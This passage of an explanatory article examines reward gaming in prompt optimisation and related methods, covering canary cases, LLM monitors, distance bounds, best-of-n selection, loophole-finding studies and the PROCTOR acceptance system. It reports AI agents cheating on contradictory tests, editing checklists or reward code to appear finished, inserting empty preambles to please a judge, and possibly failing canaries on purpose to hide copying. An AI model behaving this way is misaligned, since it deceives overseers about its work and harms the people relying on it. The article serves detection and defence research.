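Their work also shows that it is hard to be sure a case is impossible. A language model wrote the contradictory tests, and the researchers ran them against the original solution and the unchanged code. On the realistic tasks, one or the other passed 8.8 per cent of the tests with one altered value and 3.4 per cent of those with an added contradiction. The researchers removed these tests because an honest agent might have passed them and appeared to cheat. They couldn't check the short programming problems this way because those lacked standard solutions.

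False alarms can also arise in other ways with contracts. A lenient judge might accept an answer that only resembles the impossible one. An agent using the long-list prompt reports about forty clauses per contract, so it might flag the preamble without having seen any label. An agent that guesses will pass a yes-or-no canary half the time.

Canaries can also miss real cheating. Wahi concedes that an agent could use the answers selectively and fail the canary on purpose, although no agent in the field report did so. An alarm that responds only to a perfect score is easier to evade, because a single formatting mistake keeps an agent that copies every answer below 100 per cent. Investigating any pass on the canary itself is better, but this still detects only the use of leaked answers, not a stock preamble that raises the judge's score.

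An agent that works honestly always fails a canary, just as it fails a case with a wrong label. If the optimiser model reads that failure, it may adapt the prompt, as it did with the tax rules, and tell the agent to report full stops. The agent would then do worse work and pass the canary, falsely indicating a leak. Canaries should therefore be among the cases that the optimiser model never reads, and their results should not count towards the score used to select a prompt.

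A language model can also read the record of each attempt to look for cheating. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the realistic ones.

Agents also cheat less when they have an honest alternative. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help if a task seemed faulty. On the realistic tasks with contradictory tests, this cut the cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, another OpenAI model. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Under ordinary scoring, a request for help earns no points, so a prompt optimiser might remove the instruction that permits it. The company would have to give the contract agent credit for correctly reporting a faulty case, but not for using the option to avoid a difficult one.

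## Whether prompts are less exposed to gaming than trained weights

A prompt is easier to repair than a set of weights, because a developer can delete a bad instruction. It might also be harder to game in the first place. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rewriting a prompt moves an agent's behaviour less far from the original than training its weights does.
2. Scoring errors grow as behaviour moves away from the original.
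3. Prompt optimisation therefore has smaller errors to exploit.

Wahi examines this reasoning in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a framework paper with proofs and small calculated examples but no new experiments on language models. Both premises hold in some cases but not in general.

### How far a prompt can move behaviour

Wahi measures distance by KL divergence. To calculate it, take the outputs that the new policy produces and divide each one's probability under the new policy by its probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

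d(π) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

Here π₀ is the original policy, x is a task and y is an output of the new policy π. The distance is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often produces outputs that the original almost never produced.

Suppose a revision makes the contract agent begin 80 per cent of its reviews with the preamble that the judge scores highest. If the agent used the preamble in 1 per cent of reviews before, and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.8 log(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.99), or about 3.19. If the agent already used it in half of its reviews, the distance is only about 0.19. The final behaviour is the same in both cases, but the distance is much smaller when the preamble was already common.

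The first premise doesn't follow from the fact that prompts of limited length can take only finitely many forms, while training can adjust billions of weights. The number of available policies doesn't determine how far each one is from the agent's usual behaviour. If the agent would normally write a review in French once in a million times, and always obeys the instruction "Write everything in French", those four words move its behaviour by at least log(1,000,000), or 13.8.

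A limit on edits doesn't restrict the distance either. One edit can replace a large block of text, and small edits can add up if the limit applies only to each round. To control the distance, a developer would have to measure it by sampling outputs under the new prompt and comparing their probabilities under both prompts. Providers of hosted models often don't reveal these probabilities, and estimates for long outputs can be noisy.

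Weight training doesn't always move behaviour far. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that RL on a model's own outputs already favours solutions close to the original model. Developers can also subtract from the reward a penalty for distance from the original model, which limits that distance, d, more directly than a limit on the prompt's word count does.

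### What a limit on distance guarantees

If a developer limits the distance, this also limits how much extra overscoring can appear. Let e(x, y) = R̂(x, y) − R(x, y) be the scoring error on one output, so the gap g between measured reward and task reward is the average error. Suppose all errors lie within an interval of width M.

A new policy changes the average error only by moving probability from some outputs to others. If V is the total probability that moves, the average can change by at most M × V. This maximum occurs when all of the probability moves from the most underrated output to the most overrated one. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that V is at most √(d/2). Therefore

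|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2)

If both rewards run from 0 to 1, each error lies between −1 and 1, so M is at most 2. With d = 0.02, the square root is 0.1 and the gap can grow by at most 0.2.

The bound applies to prompts, weights and selection among outputs, as long as the developer controls d itself. It limits only how much the gap grows. The original prompt's score may already be far too high, and a small move may make the work worse.

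The bound is also less useful than the example suggests, because the distance for a long text is the sum of the distances at each token. A total of 0.02 over a review of 1,000 tokens allows an average of only 0.00002 per token. With M = 2, the bound reaches 2 when d is 2. The gap can never change by more than 2, so the bound gives no information from there on. The revision that raised the share of reviews with the preamble from 1 to 80 per cent has a d well above 2.

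A developer can also tighten the bound by reducing M. Suppose the contract judge could make mistakes only in the agent's favour and only about reasons, which make up 0.2 of the score. M would then be 0.2, and the gap could grow by at most 0.02 at the same distance.

None of this proves the second premise, since the bound is only an upper limit on the error and the actual error may be far lower. Experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2023 are the classic evidence that optimising harder against a learned reward can eventually reduce quality. According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, quality declines in a similar way under methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, when they are allowed to move further from the original model. These results come from weight training and from selection among outputs, not from prompt optimisation.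 They show that errors can grow as a policy moves away from the original, but not that a policy close to the original is safe.

### A shorter move with a larger error

Wahi gives a counterexample with three possible outputs, each of which the original policy produces with probability 1/3. None has any real value, but the judge gives the second a score of 1. One method can choose between the original policy and a distant one, and another between the original and a nearby one.

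| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 (scores 1) | Output 3 | Distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Distant policy | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Nearby policy | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The method that can move the policy further from the original has a maximum gap of 1/3, which it gets by keeping the original policy. Its distant policy moves away from the output that the judge overrates. The method with the shorter reach can increase the gap to 0.4 at about a twentieth of the distance, because it moves the policy towards that output.

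The bound still holds in both cases. All errors here lie between 0 and 1, so M is 1 and the gap can grow by at most 0.082 for the nearby policy and 0.374 for the distant one. The gap actually grows by 0.067 for the nearby policy, most of the permitted increase, and shrinks by 0.183 for the distant one.

If weight training can reproduce the behaviour of every prompt, its largest possible gap is at least as large as that of prompt optimisation, because it can produce every policy that prompting can. This condition is plausible, since developers can train a model to imitate its own behaviour under a prompt, but Wahi notes that it would have to be shown for the particular model and training method. Even then, the comparison concerns only the worst policy each method could produce, which a search may never find.

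### Picking the best of several outputs

For best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring of n outputs, the distance does have a known limit. A theorem in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) states that

d ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is 1.20 for the best of eight outputs and 3.62 for the best of 100. Within that limit, selection can still concentrate on outputs that the judge overrates.

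Suppose one contract review in ten happens to contain a phrase that makes the judge overscore it by 0.2, and the reviews are otherwise equally good. A single review is overscored by 0.02 on average. If the company generates eight reviews and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. The average overscoring rises to 0.11 without any change in how the agent writes.

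*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the task reward must either rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n grows. An imperfect score therefore doesn't always cause a decline, and a developer who sees an early decline can't be sure it will continue.

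When the task reward rises and then falls as n grows, the best n is where the reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm to find this n, but it needs examples with a trustworthy score as well as the judge's. They also tested softened selection, which chooses output i with probability proportional to exp(λ r_i), where r_i is the output's score. A small λ makes the choice almost random, while a very large λ almost always picks the top-scoring output. Intermediate values reduce the damage from a single overestimated score.

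*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar problem in models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores. Softening the selection helped only modestly with 75 candidates, and no single setting was best on both of the study's measures under every type of scoring error.

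### Rare and common exploits

Whether a limited method is safer depends partly on how often the original policy produces the outputs that the judge overrates. Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and two faulty scores. One score overrates two rare outputs, while the other overrates a worthless output that the original policy produces half the time.

| Output | Original probability | Task reward | Score with rare errors | Score with a common error |
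|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A limited method represents prompting. It can shift probability only along one fixed line, from a towards e or back, up to a set strength. A flexible method represents weight training and can raise or lower the probability of each output separately according to its score. The next table shows the result of each method at its strongest setting, along with two cases of best-of-n selection. Some of the values are calculated from Wahi's probabilities and formulas and do not appear in his text.

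| Method | Measured, rare errors | Task, rare errors | Measured, common error | Task, common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Limited method | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Flexible method | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Best of 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Best of 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

When the exploit is rare, the limits help. The limited method can't produce d and e without also producing more of c, the best output, so the task reward nearly doubles. The flexible method does even better at first, peaking at a task reward of 0.67, but then concentrates on d and e. Selection does best with eight outputs, and with 100 it does worse than the original policy.

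When the exploit is common, the limits give no protection. The limited method raises the probability of output a from 50 to 92 per cent and loses most of the task reward. It ends with less task reward than the flexible method, which keeps some probability on c because c scores almost as well as a. The limited method also moves a shorter distance when it does this harm (0.44) than when it improved the work (1.22).

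These figures don't show how often either situation arises with real prompts. Wahi chose the fixed line himself, which happens to prevent the limited method from isolating the rare exploits. A real prompt can name a rare exploit directly. In Wahi's production case, the optimiser model wrote the vocabulary that the judge scored highly into a mandatory preamble, so the exploit didn't depend on the agent using those words by chance.

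An earlier experiment shows that a model can find rare exploits by reading feedback. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a checklist of unfinished research tasks. The models could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist file to make the work appear finished. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect on it and try again within the same conversation, it found the exploit in 2 per cent of runs. Other models found it in up to 97 per cent of runs.

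This was refinement within a conversation, and it produced no reusable prompt. The task also could not be completed honestly. But the optimiser model in a prompt loop also reads rewards and proposes something new, so an exploit that the agent rarely tries unaided may still be easy for it to find.

### Experiments that compare the methods

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared RL with three methods that leave the weights fixed. They built 72 simulated rule systems, such as airline ticketing and bankruptcy law. In each, the model reads the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan to earn as many points as possible. The model is not told to look for loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions and calculates the score. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it, and the search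 continues.

Thirty-two of the environments recreate real regulations as they stood before legislators or regulators closed known loopholes. In the airline case, RL produced a plan that included "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper flight with a stop at the real destination and skips the last leg. This one plan matched nine of the ten real amendments. The other 40 environments contain planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in the same settings rewritten as fiction.

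Every method had 60 attempts per environment. Best-of-n used all of them at once, with no feedback. IterPrompt kept the model fixed but added each newly closed loophole to its prompt. EvoPrompt combined and mutated the best plans. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes, realistic | Planted loopholes, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
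| RL | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| IterPrompt | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

RL found the most loopholes in real regulations, and a larger share of its plans there matched a known loophole. Best-of-n and EvoPrompt did better in the fictional settings, so the methods have no consistent ranking. The results are weak evidence about prompt optimisers like GEPA, because IterPrompt has no optimiser model that writes better instructions, and EvoPrompt revised plans here instead of prompts.

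Liu and colleagues also report a 25-fold gap between RL and IterPrompt, which has attracted more attention than the table. The 25-fold figure compares the highest scores in a single social-media environment, where IterPrompt reached 720 points. That environment awards points for views, so one successful strategy can multiply the total. As Wahi points out, the gap does not measure how much more reward gaming RL produces in general.

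In another test relevant to the distance argument, they trained the model on three of the real regulations with penalties for moving away from its original behaviour. RL found 70 per cent of the loopholes on average without a penalty, and between 67 and 73 per cent with five different penalty strengths. Some of these loopholes may have been close to what the original model would write, since best-of-n found more than half of the loopholes in the full set of real regulations without any training. If so, limiting the distance would do little to stop the model from finding them.

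However, the effects of training carried over to new tasks. A model trained only on the real regulations later found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on those environments. Training had apparently taught it a general skill at finding loopholes. An optimised prompt might also transfer such a skill, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

Comparisons that do use prompt optimisation disagree about whether it earns more reward than RL. In two of the three environments in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as RL, but GEPA beat RL on average in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues. However, the method that earns more reward doesn't necessarily game more. A better test would run both methods against the same flawed judge until they reached the same measured reward, then have experts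 compare the quality of the work.

### When developers combine the methods

Many systems combine all three methods. A developer may optimise the prompt, generate several outputs with it, keep the one that scores highest and later train a model on the selected outputs. Each step can amplify the gaming from the step before.

Suppose a revised prompt raises the share of reviews that contain the overrated phrase from 10 to 40 per cent.

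| Setup | Returned reviews with the phrase | Average overscoring |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one review | 10% | 0.02 |
| Revised prompt, one review | 40% | 0.08 |
| Original prompt, best of eight | 57% | 0.11 |
| Revised prompt, best of eight | 98% | 0.20 |

If the company then trains a model to imitate the selected reviews, the new model may use the phrase almost every time, even with the original prompt and without selection. Deleting the instruction that began the process would then no longer remove the phrase.

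Adding the limits on the separate steps doesn't give a limit on the total change. The bound for best-of-n applies to the distance from the prompt that generated the outputs, not from the original prompt. If only the presence of the phrase is counted, the revised prompt moves behaviour by 0.31, and selection moves it a further 0.82 from there. The distance from the original policy to the final one is 2.18, nearly twice the sum, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A developer who relied on the limit of 1.20 for the best of eight would underestimate the total change. Wahi therefore recommends testing the combined system even if each part has passed its own tests.

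McKee-Reid and colleagues observed that gaming learned from feedback can carry over into a model's weights. They let GPT-4o mini reflect on its rewards over several attempts, then trained it on the highest-scoring attempts, repeating this on a series of increasingly serious tasks. In two of three runs, the trained model occasionally edited the code that calculated its reward, on a task it had not trained on and without a chance to reflect first. This never happened when the training examples came from single attempts. The behaviour was very rare and the experiment was small. Every successful example in the training data also involved gaming, which would be unusual in practice.

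Combining prompt optimisation with RL can also reduce how much the weights change. Tiwari and colleagues alternated between GEPA and RL so that the prompts could hold lessons about a task while the weights changed more slowly. At the same reward, the weights had moved up to 70 per cent less from the original model than with RL alone, and the models learned a second task better afterwards.

If an exploit stayed in the prompts of such a system, a developer could find and delete it. But RL also rewards what the agent does under those prompts, so training could gradually teach the model to use the exploit even without the instruction. Tiwari and colleagues measured distance and performance, not gaming, so their results don't show which of these would happen.

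## Deciding which prompt changes to accept

Every prompt optimiser needs a rule for when to replace a prompt with its revision. If it accepts a revision that contains a shortcut, the shortcut affects every later task, and later revisions build on it. A developer can compare the two versions and restore the old one, but first needs a way to tell that the new one is worse.

Wahi designed a system called PROCTOR around this decision, after the failures in his contract and code-quality suites.

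### How PROCTOR divides the work

PROCTOR separates diagnosing, drafting, reviewing and applying a change, so that no component can complete a bad change alone. One round has five steps:

1. A critic reads the current prompt and the failed training cases, and explains what went wrong. It may not suggest wording, because a model that does both jobs can invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it was going to make anyway.
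2. The optimiser model turns the diagnosis into a patch, which is a short list of edits. It can't run tests or see the scoring software.
3. A coordinator, the only component with tools, runs four mechanical checks. It rejects a patch that makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's declared output format.
4. A reviewing model reads the patch and judges whether it is general, concise, consistent with the rest of the prompt and possible to carry out.
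5. The coordinator applies an approved patch and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate falls, the critic and the optimiser model try to repair the patch. After three failed attempts, the coordinator restores the old prompt.

The reviewing model can't overrule a mechanical rejection. It is a language-model judge, and it reads text written to get its approval. Wahi also concedes that the optimiser model retains earlier objections when it retries within a round, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only fit the reviewing model's preferences.

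### The acceptance rule

Let p be the current prompt and p′ the patched one. M(p′) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p′) is 1 if the reviewing model approves it, and S_train is the pass rate on the training cases. In this notation, PROCTOR keeps the patch only if

M(p′) = 1  and  T(p′) = 1  and  S_train(p′) ≥ S_train(p)

The order of the tests saves money. In one round on Wahi's 100-case suite, the critic, optimiser model and reviewing model together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite used about 45 million.

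The last condition is fairly weak. It uses the same cases that the optimiser model has been working on, and it accepts ties, so a patch that fixes two cases and breaks two others stays in the prompt. It also uses the same judge as the rest of the loop. In the contract example, that judge rewards the empty preamble. Adding the preamble is a single edit that mentions no files and doesn't change the output format, so only the reviewing model could stop the wording revision.

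The honest revision might have more trouble passing the mechanical checks, because its instruction to read every schedule and annex resembles the file-reading instructions they prohibit. If the checks rejected it, the reviewing model could not overrule them, and the optimiser model would have to reword the instruction.

### Stricter tests of improvement

An average can rise while a revision breaks cases that the agent used to handle. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, therefore compare the old and new instructions case by case. Suppose a revision fixes w cases and breaks ℓ of the n cases that the old version solved. Their rule accepts it only if

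w − λℓ > 0,  ℓ/n ≤ τ  and  Pr[B ≥ w] < α

Here λ is the number of fixed cases needed to make up for one broken case, and is at least 1. τ limits the share of solved cases that a revision may break. B is the number of successes in w + ℓ trials that each succeed with probability λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the last condition compares the result with fair coin tosses. If eight cases change, all eight would be fixed by chance 0.4 per cent of the time, and at least five would be fixed by chance 36 per cent of the time.

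They tested the rule on instruction documents for agents with fixed weights, using five benchmarks and four models. In 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, edits accepted under the rule broke a smaller share of previously solved cases than edits accepted for any rise in the average. The rule also gave the highest final score in all 20 combinations.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares using the simple rule to testing many hypotheses on one small dataset and keeping the lucky ones. The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models and a prompt with one planted harmful instruction. The simple rule accepted many useless changes, with 30 to 42 per cent of those it accepted bringing no improvement on fresh questions. A stricter sequential test accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction.

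However, a rule that rejects bad changes can also reject good ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, fixed their hypotheses in advance and found that none of three stricter rules beat simple acceptance over whole runs. On a question-classification task, a significance test much like the one in *SAGE* gave up 7.4 points of improvement with one model and 12.3 with another. They suggest that a prompt chosen partly by luck has an inflated score that later revisions must beat, so the simple rule may become stricter by itself. *SAGE* reports better final scores with a stricter rule, perhaps because its tasks and proposal methods differ. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that, in one configuration, testing revisions before adopting them helped mainly by letting the search try several candidates, and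 that testing a single candidate brought no significant gain.

These experiments used answers that software could check, so they don't show whether a stricter rule resists gaming of a judge. The contract example suggests that it may not. The honest revision finds one more clause and loses none, which would happen half the time if gains and losses were equally likely. If the two reasons the judge accepted before still pass, the wording revision gains six accepted reasons and loses none, which would happen only 1.6 per cent of the time under the same assumption. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a case-by-case test of the criterion each revision improves would therefore accept the wording revision, which adds an empty preamble, and reject the honest revision, which produces a better review.

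The test also needs more cases than the company has. The first prompt already finds six of the ten clauses, so even a perfect prompt could find only four more, and a fair coin lands heads four times in a row 6.25 per cent of the time.

### Limits on edits and examples

PROCTOR allows at most two instruction edits and one new example per patch. The limit on instruction edits rises to five if the critic finds that the prompt needs restructuring. Examples have the tighter limit because copying a case is the most direct way to memorise it.

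Neither limit applies to the whole run. In a typical five-round run, the loop could add five examples, enough to cover more than half of Wahi's smallest suite. In his framework paper, Wahi therefore recommends recording the prompt's total length, its number of examples and the cumulative change, and testing for changes in behaviour on separate inputs.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* how quickly prompts can grow. They used GEPA to improve two prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations, and language-model judges scored the reports. Three revisions, each to only one of the prompts, lengthened the prompt text from 1,069 to 3,611 words. Nearly half of the final text was an answer key copied from training questions.

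The answer key earned no extra reward, even on the questions it came from. But stored cases can mislead a prompt search in other settings. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) describes a test with invented labels in which prompts contained up to eight of the examples later used to choose among them. Prompts with more of these examples scored better in selection and worse on held-out cases. A long list of stored answers is therefore a reason to test a prompt on new cases, but it doesn't prove that the prompt's score is inflated.

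### What a held-out set can show

PROCTOR runs the starting prompt on the whole suite once, then sets aside about a fifth of the cases, keeping the share of passes similar in both parts. The split stays fixed for the run. The critic, the optimiser model and the reviewing model never receive the held-out cases, and the coordinator reads only their overall pass rate. If the training score rises while the held-out score does not, the coordinator records a warning, but the held-out score can't cause the formula to reject a patch.

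Excluding the held-out score from the acceptance rule partly protects it. Each time a loop uses the same cases to choose between two versions of a prompt, the result reveals one bit about those cases. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows that a search can inflate its score using only these bits. The possible inflation is roughly proportional to √(k/N), where k is the number of comparisons and N the number of cases, so four times as many comparisons allow about twice the inflation.

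His experiments optimised programs for graphics processors, not prompts. Sixteen of 53 improvements did not carry over to a configuration that the search had never measured. Three task descriptions disclosed that configuration by mistake, and some winning programs contained a special branch for it. Those programs passed the held-out test, so a leak can make the test's results falsely reassuring.

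Developers can leak information too. If the contract company restarts a run because its held-out score is disappointing, or releases the best of five runs, it has used the held-out cases to choose a prompt. Wahi recommends keeping a further set of cases that nobody uses until the end. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges of clinical notes, supports this recommendation. Gains of five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to accept prompts did not appear on 47 untouched ones. The study also recommends keeping all cases from one consultation on the same side of the split, since they share a transcript. For the company, this would mean keeping contracts based on the same template together.

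Hu and Tang measured how much reusing the same questions inflates a prompt's score. At the end of their runs, the score on reused questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. When they ran GEPA on question classification with 16 selection cases, the selection score rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. In their own loops, scoring the first prompt and a late one on 64 unused questions cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This removes the bias on average, but an error of 5.7 points can still hide a modest improvement.

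Testing on new cases also doesn't expose a shortcut that works on the judge if the same judge scores them. If the contract judge accepts reasons because of a preamble, it will accept them on held-out contracts as well, and both scores will rise. Detecting the shortcut requires a different judge or the company's lawyers. Lumer and colleagues tested their optimised prompt on new cases and with a new judge. It beat the original by 0.079, on a scale from 0 to 1, on 500 tasks about other topics, and the gain persisted under a judge from another model family. This is stronger evidence than either test alone, though two judges may share a preference.

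Wahi's best evidence of generalisation comes from the 100-case suite, where the score rose by 11.1 points on the training cases (nine of 81) and 10.5 points on the held-out cases (two of 19). Rerunning an unchanged suite can move the result by one case, so the held-out gain could easily have been 5 or 16 points. The similar gains are evidence against memorisation of the training cases, but a language model judged both sets, so a shortcut that exploits the judge could also have raised both scores.

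The other held-out sets contain four to eight cases, so each case is worth 12.5 to 25 points. PROCTOR sets no cases aside in suites of fewer than 20, and seven of the ten suites are that small. Even 24 cases can be too few to compare prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each solved 16 of 24 development cases but differed by more than eight points on 120 held-out ones.

### Thirteen rejections

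Wahi reports that the automatic checks rejected or reversed a change 13 times in roughly 50 rounds.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Patch added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The six reversals are the most convincing, because the coordinator measured the harm. One patch lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent, a far larger drop than an ordinary rerun would produce. The reviewing model had approved all six patches, so its approval is weak evidence of how a patch will behave. But a simpler loop that tests each revision and discards those that lower the score could also have caught them.

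The other seven are harder to interpret. One is the placeholder prompt, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The canary alarm resembles the accidental discovery in his early runs that gave him the idea for canaries. PROCTOR's written instructions allowed three examples per patch but its mechanical check allowed one, which seems to have caused both rejections for too many examples.

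None of the 13 patches used empty wording to score well with the judge or deleted correct rules to match a wrong label. The count doesn't show how many harmful patches passed or how many good ones the checks blocked.

These results therefore can't show how much PROCTOR reduces gaming. They come from one author's field report on his own system, tested on small suites with one run per result and models from a single family. The report doesn't compare PROCTOR with a loop that lacks the checks, and it leaves PROCTOR's performance, including against a control optimiser, to a companion paper. The design is still sensible, since removing an agent's access to stored answers or refusing a prompt that breaks the output format doesn't require a statistical argument.

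PROCTOR's acceptance rule has no independent measure of quality, so it does not reliably protect against the first two classes of gaming. The table therefore includes checks from outside PROCTOR.

| Class of gaming | Check that can catch it | Cases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the judge | Experts or a different judge compare outputs from before and after the change | Wording that appeals to both judges, or that also persuades the experts |
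| Exploiting what the rubric omits | Experts compare outputs without using the rubric | Faults that the experts don't look for or can't see in the output |
| Copying answers within reach | Removing the files, with a canary case as an alarm | Access routes left open, if the agent fails the canary |
| Storing test cases in the prompt | Limits on examples, a search for copied text, and held-out cases | Paraphrased cases added gradually, if the held-out cases resemble them |
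| Exploiting faults in the scoring software | Checking the output format and counting unreadable outputs as failures | Readable outputs that the software scores wrongly |
| Adapting to wrong labels | Experts check a sample of labels and every deleted rule | Wrong labels outside the sample that add a plausible new rule |
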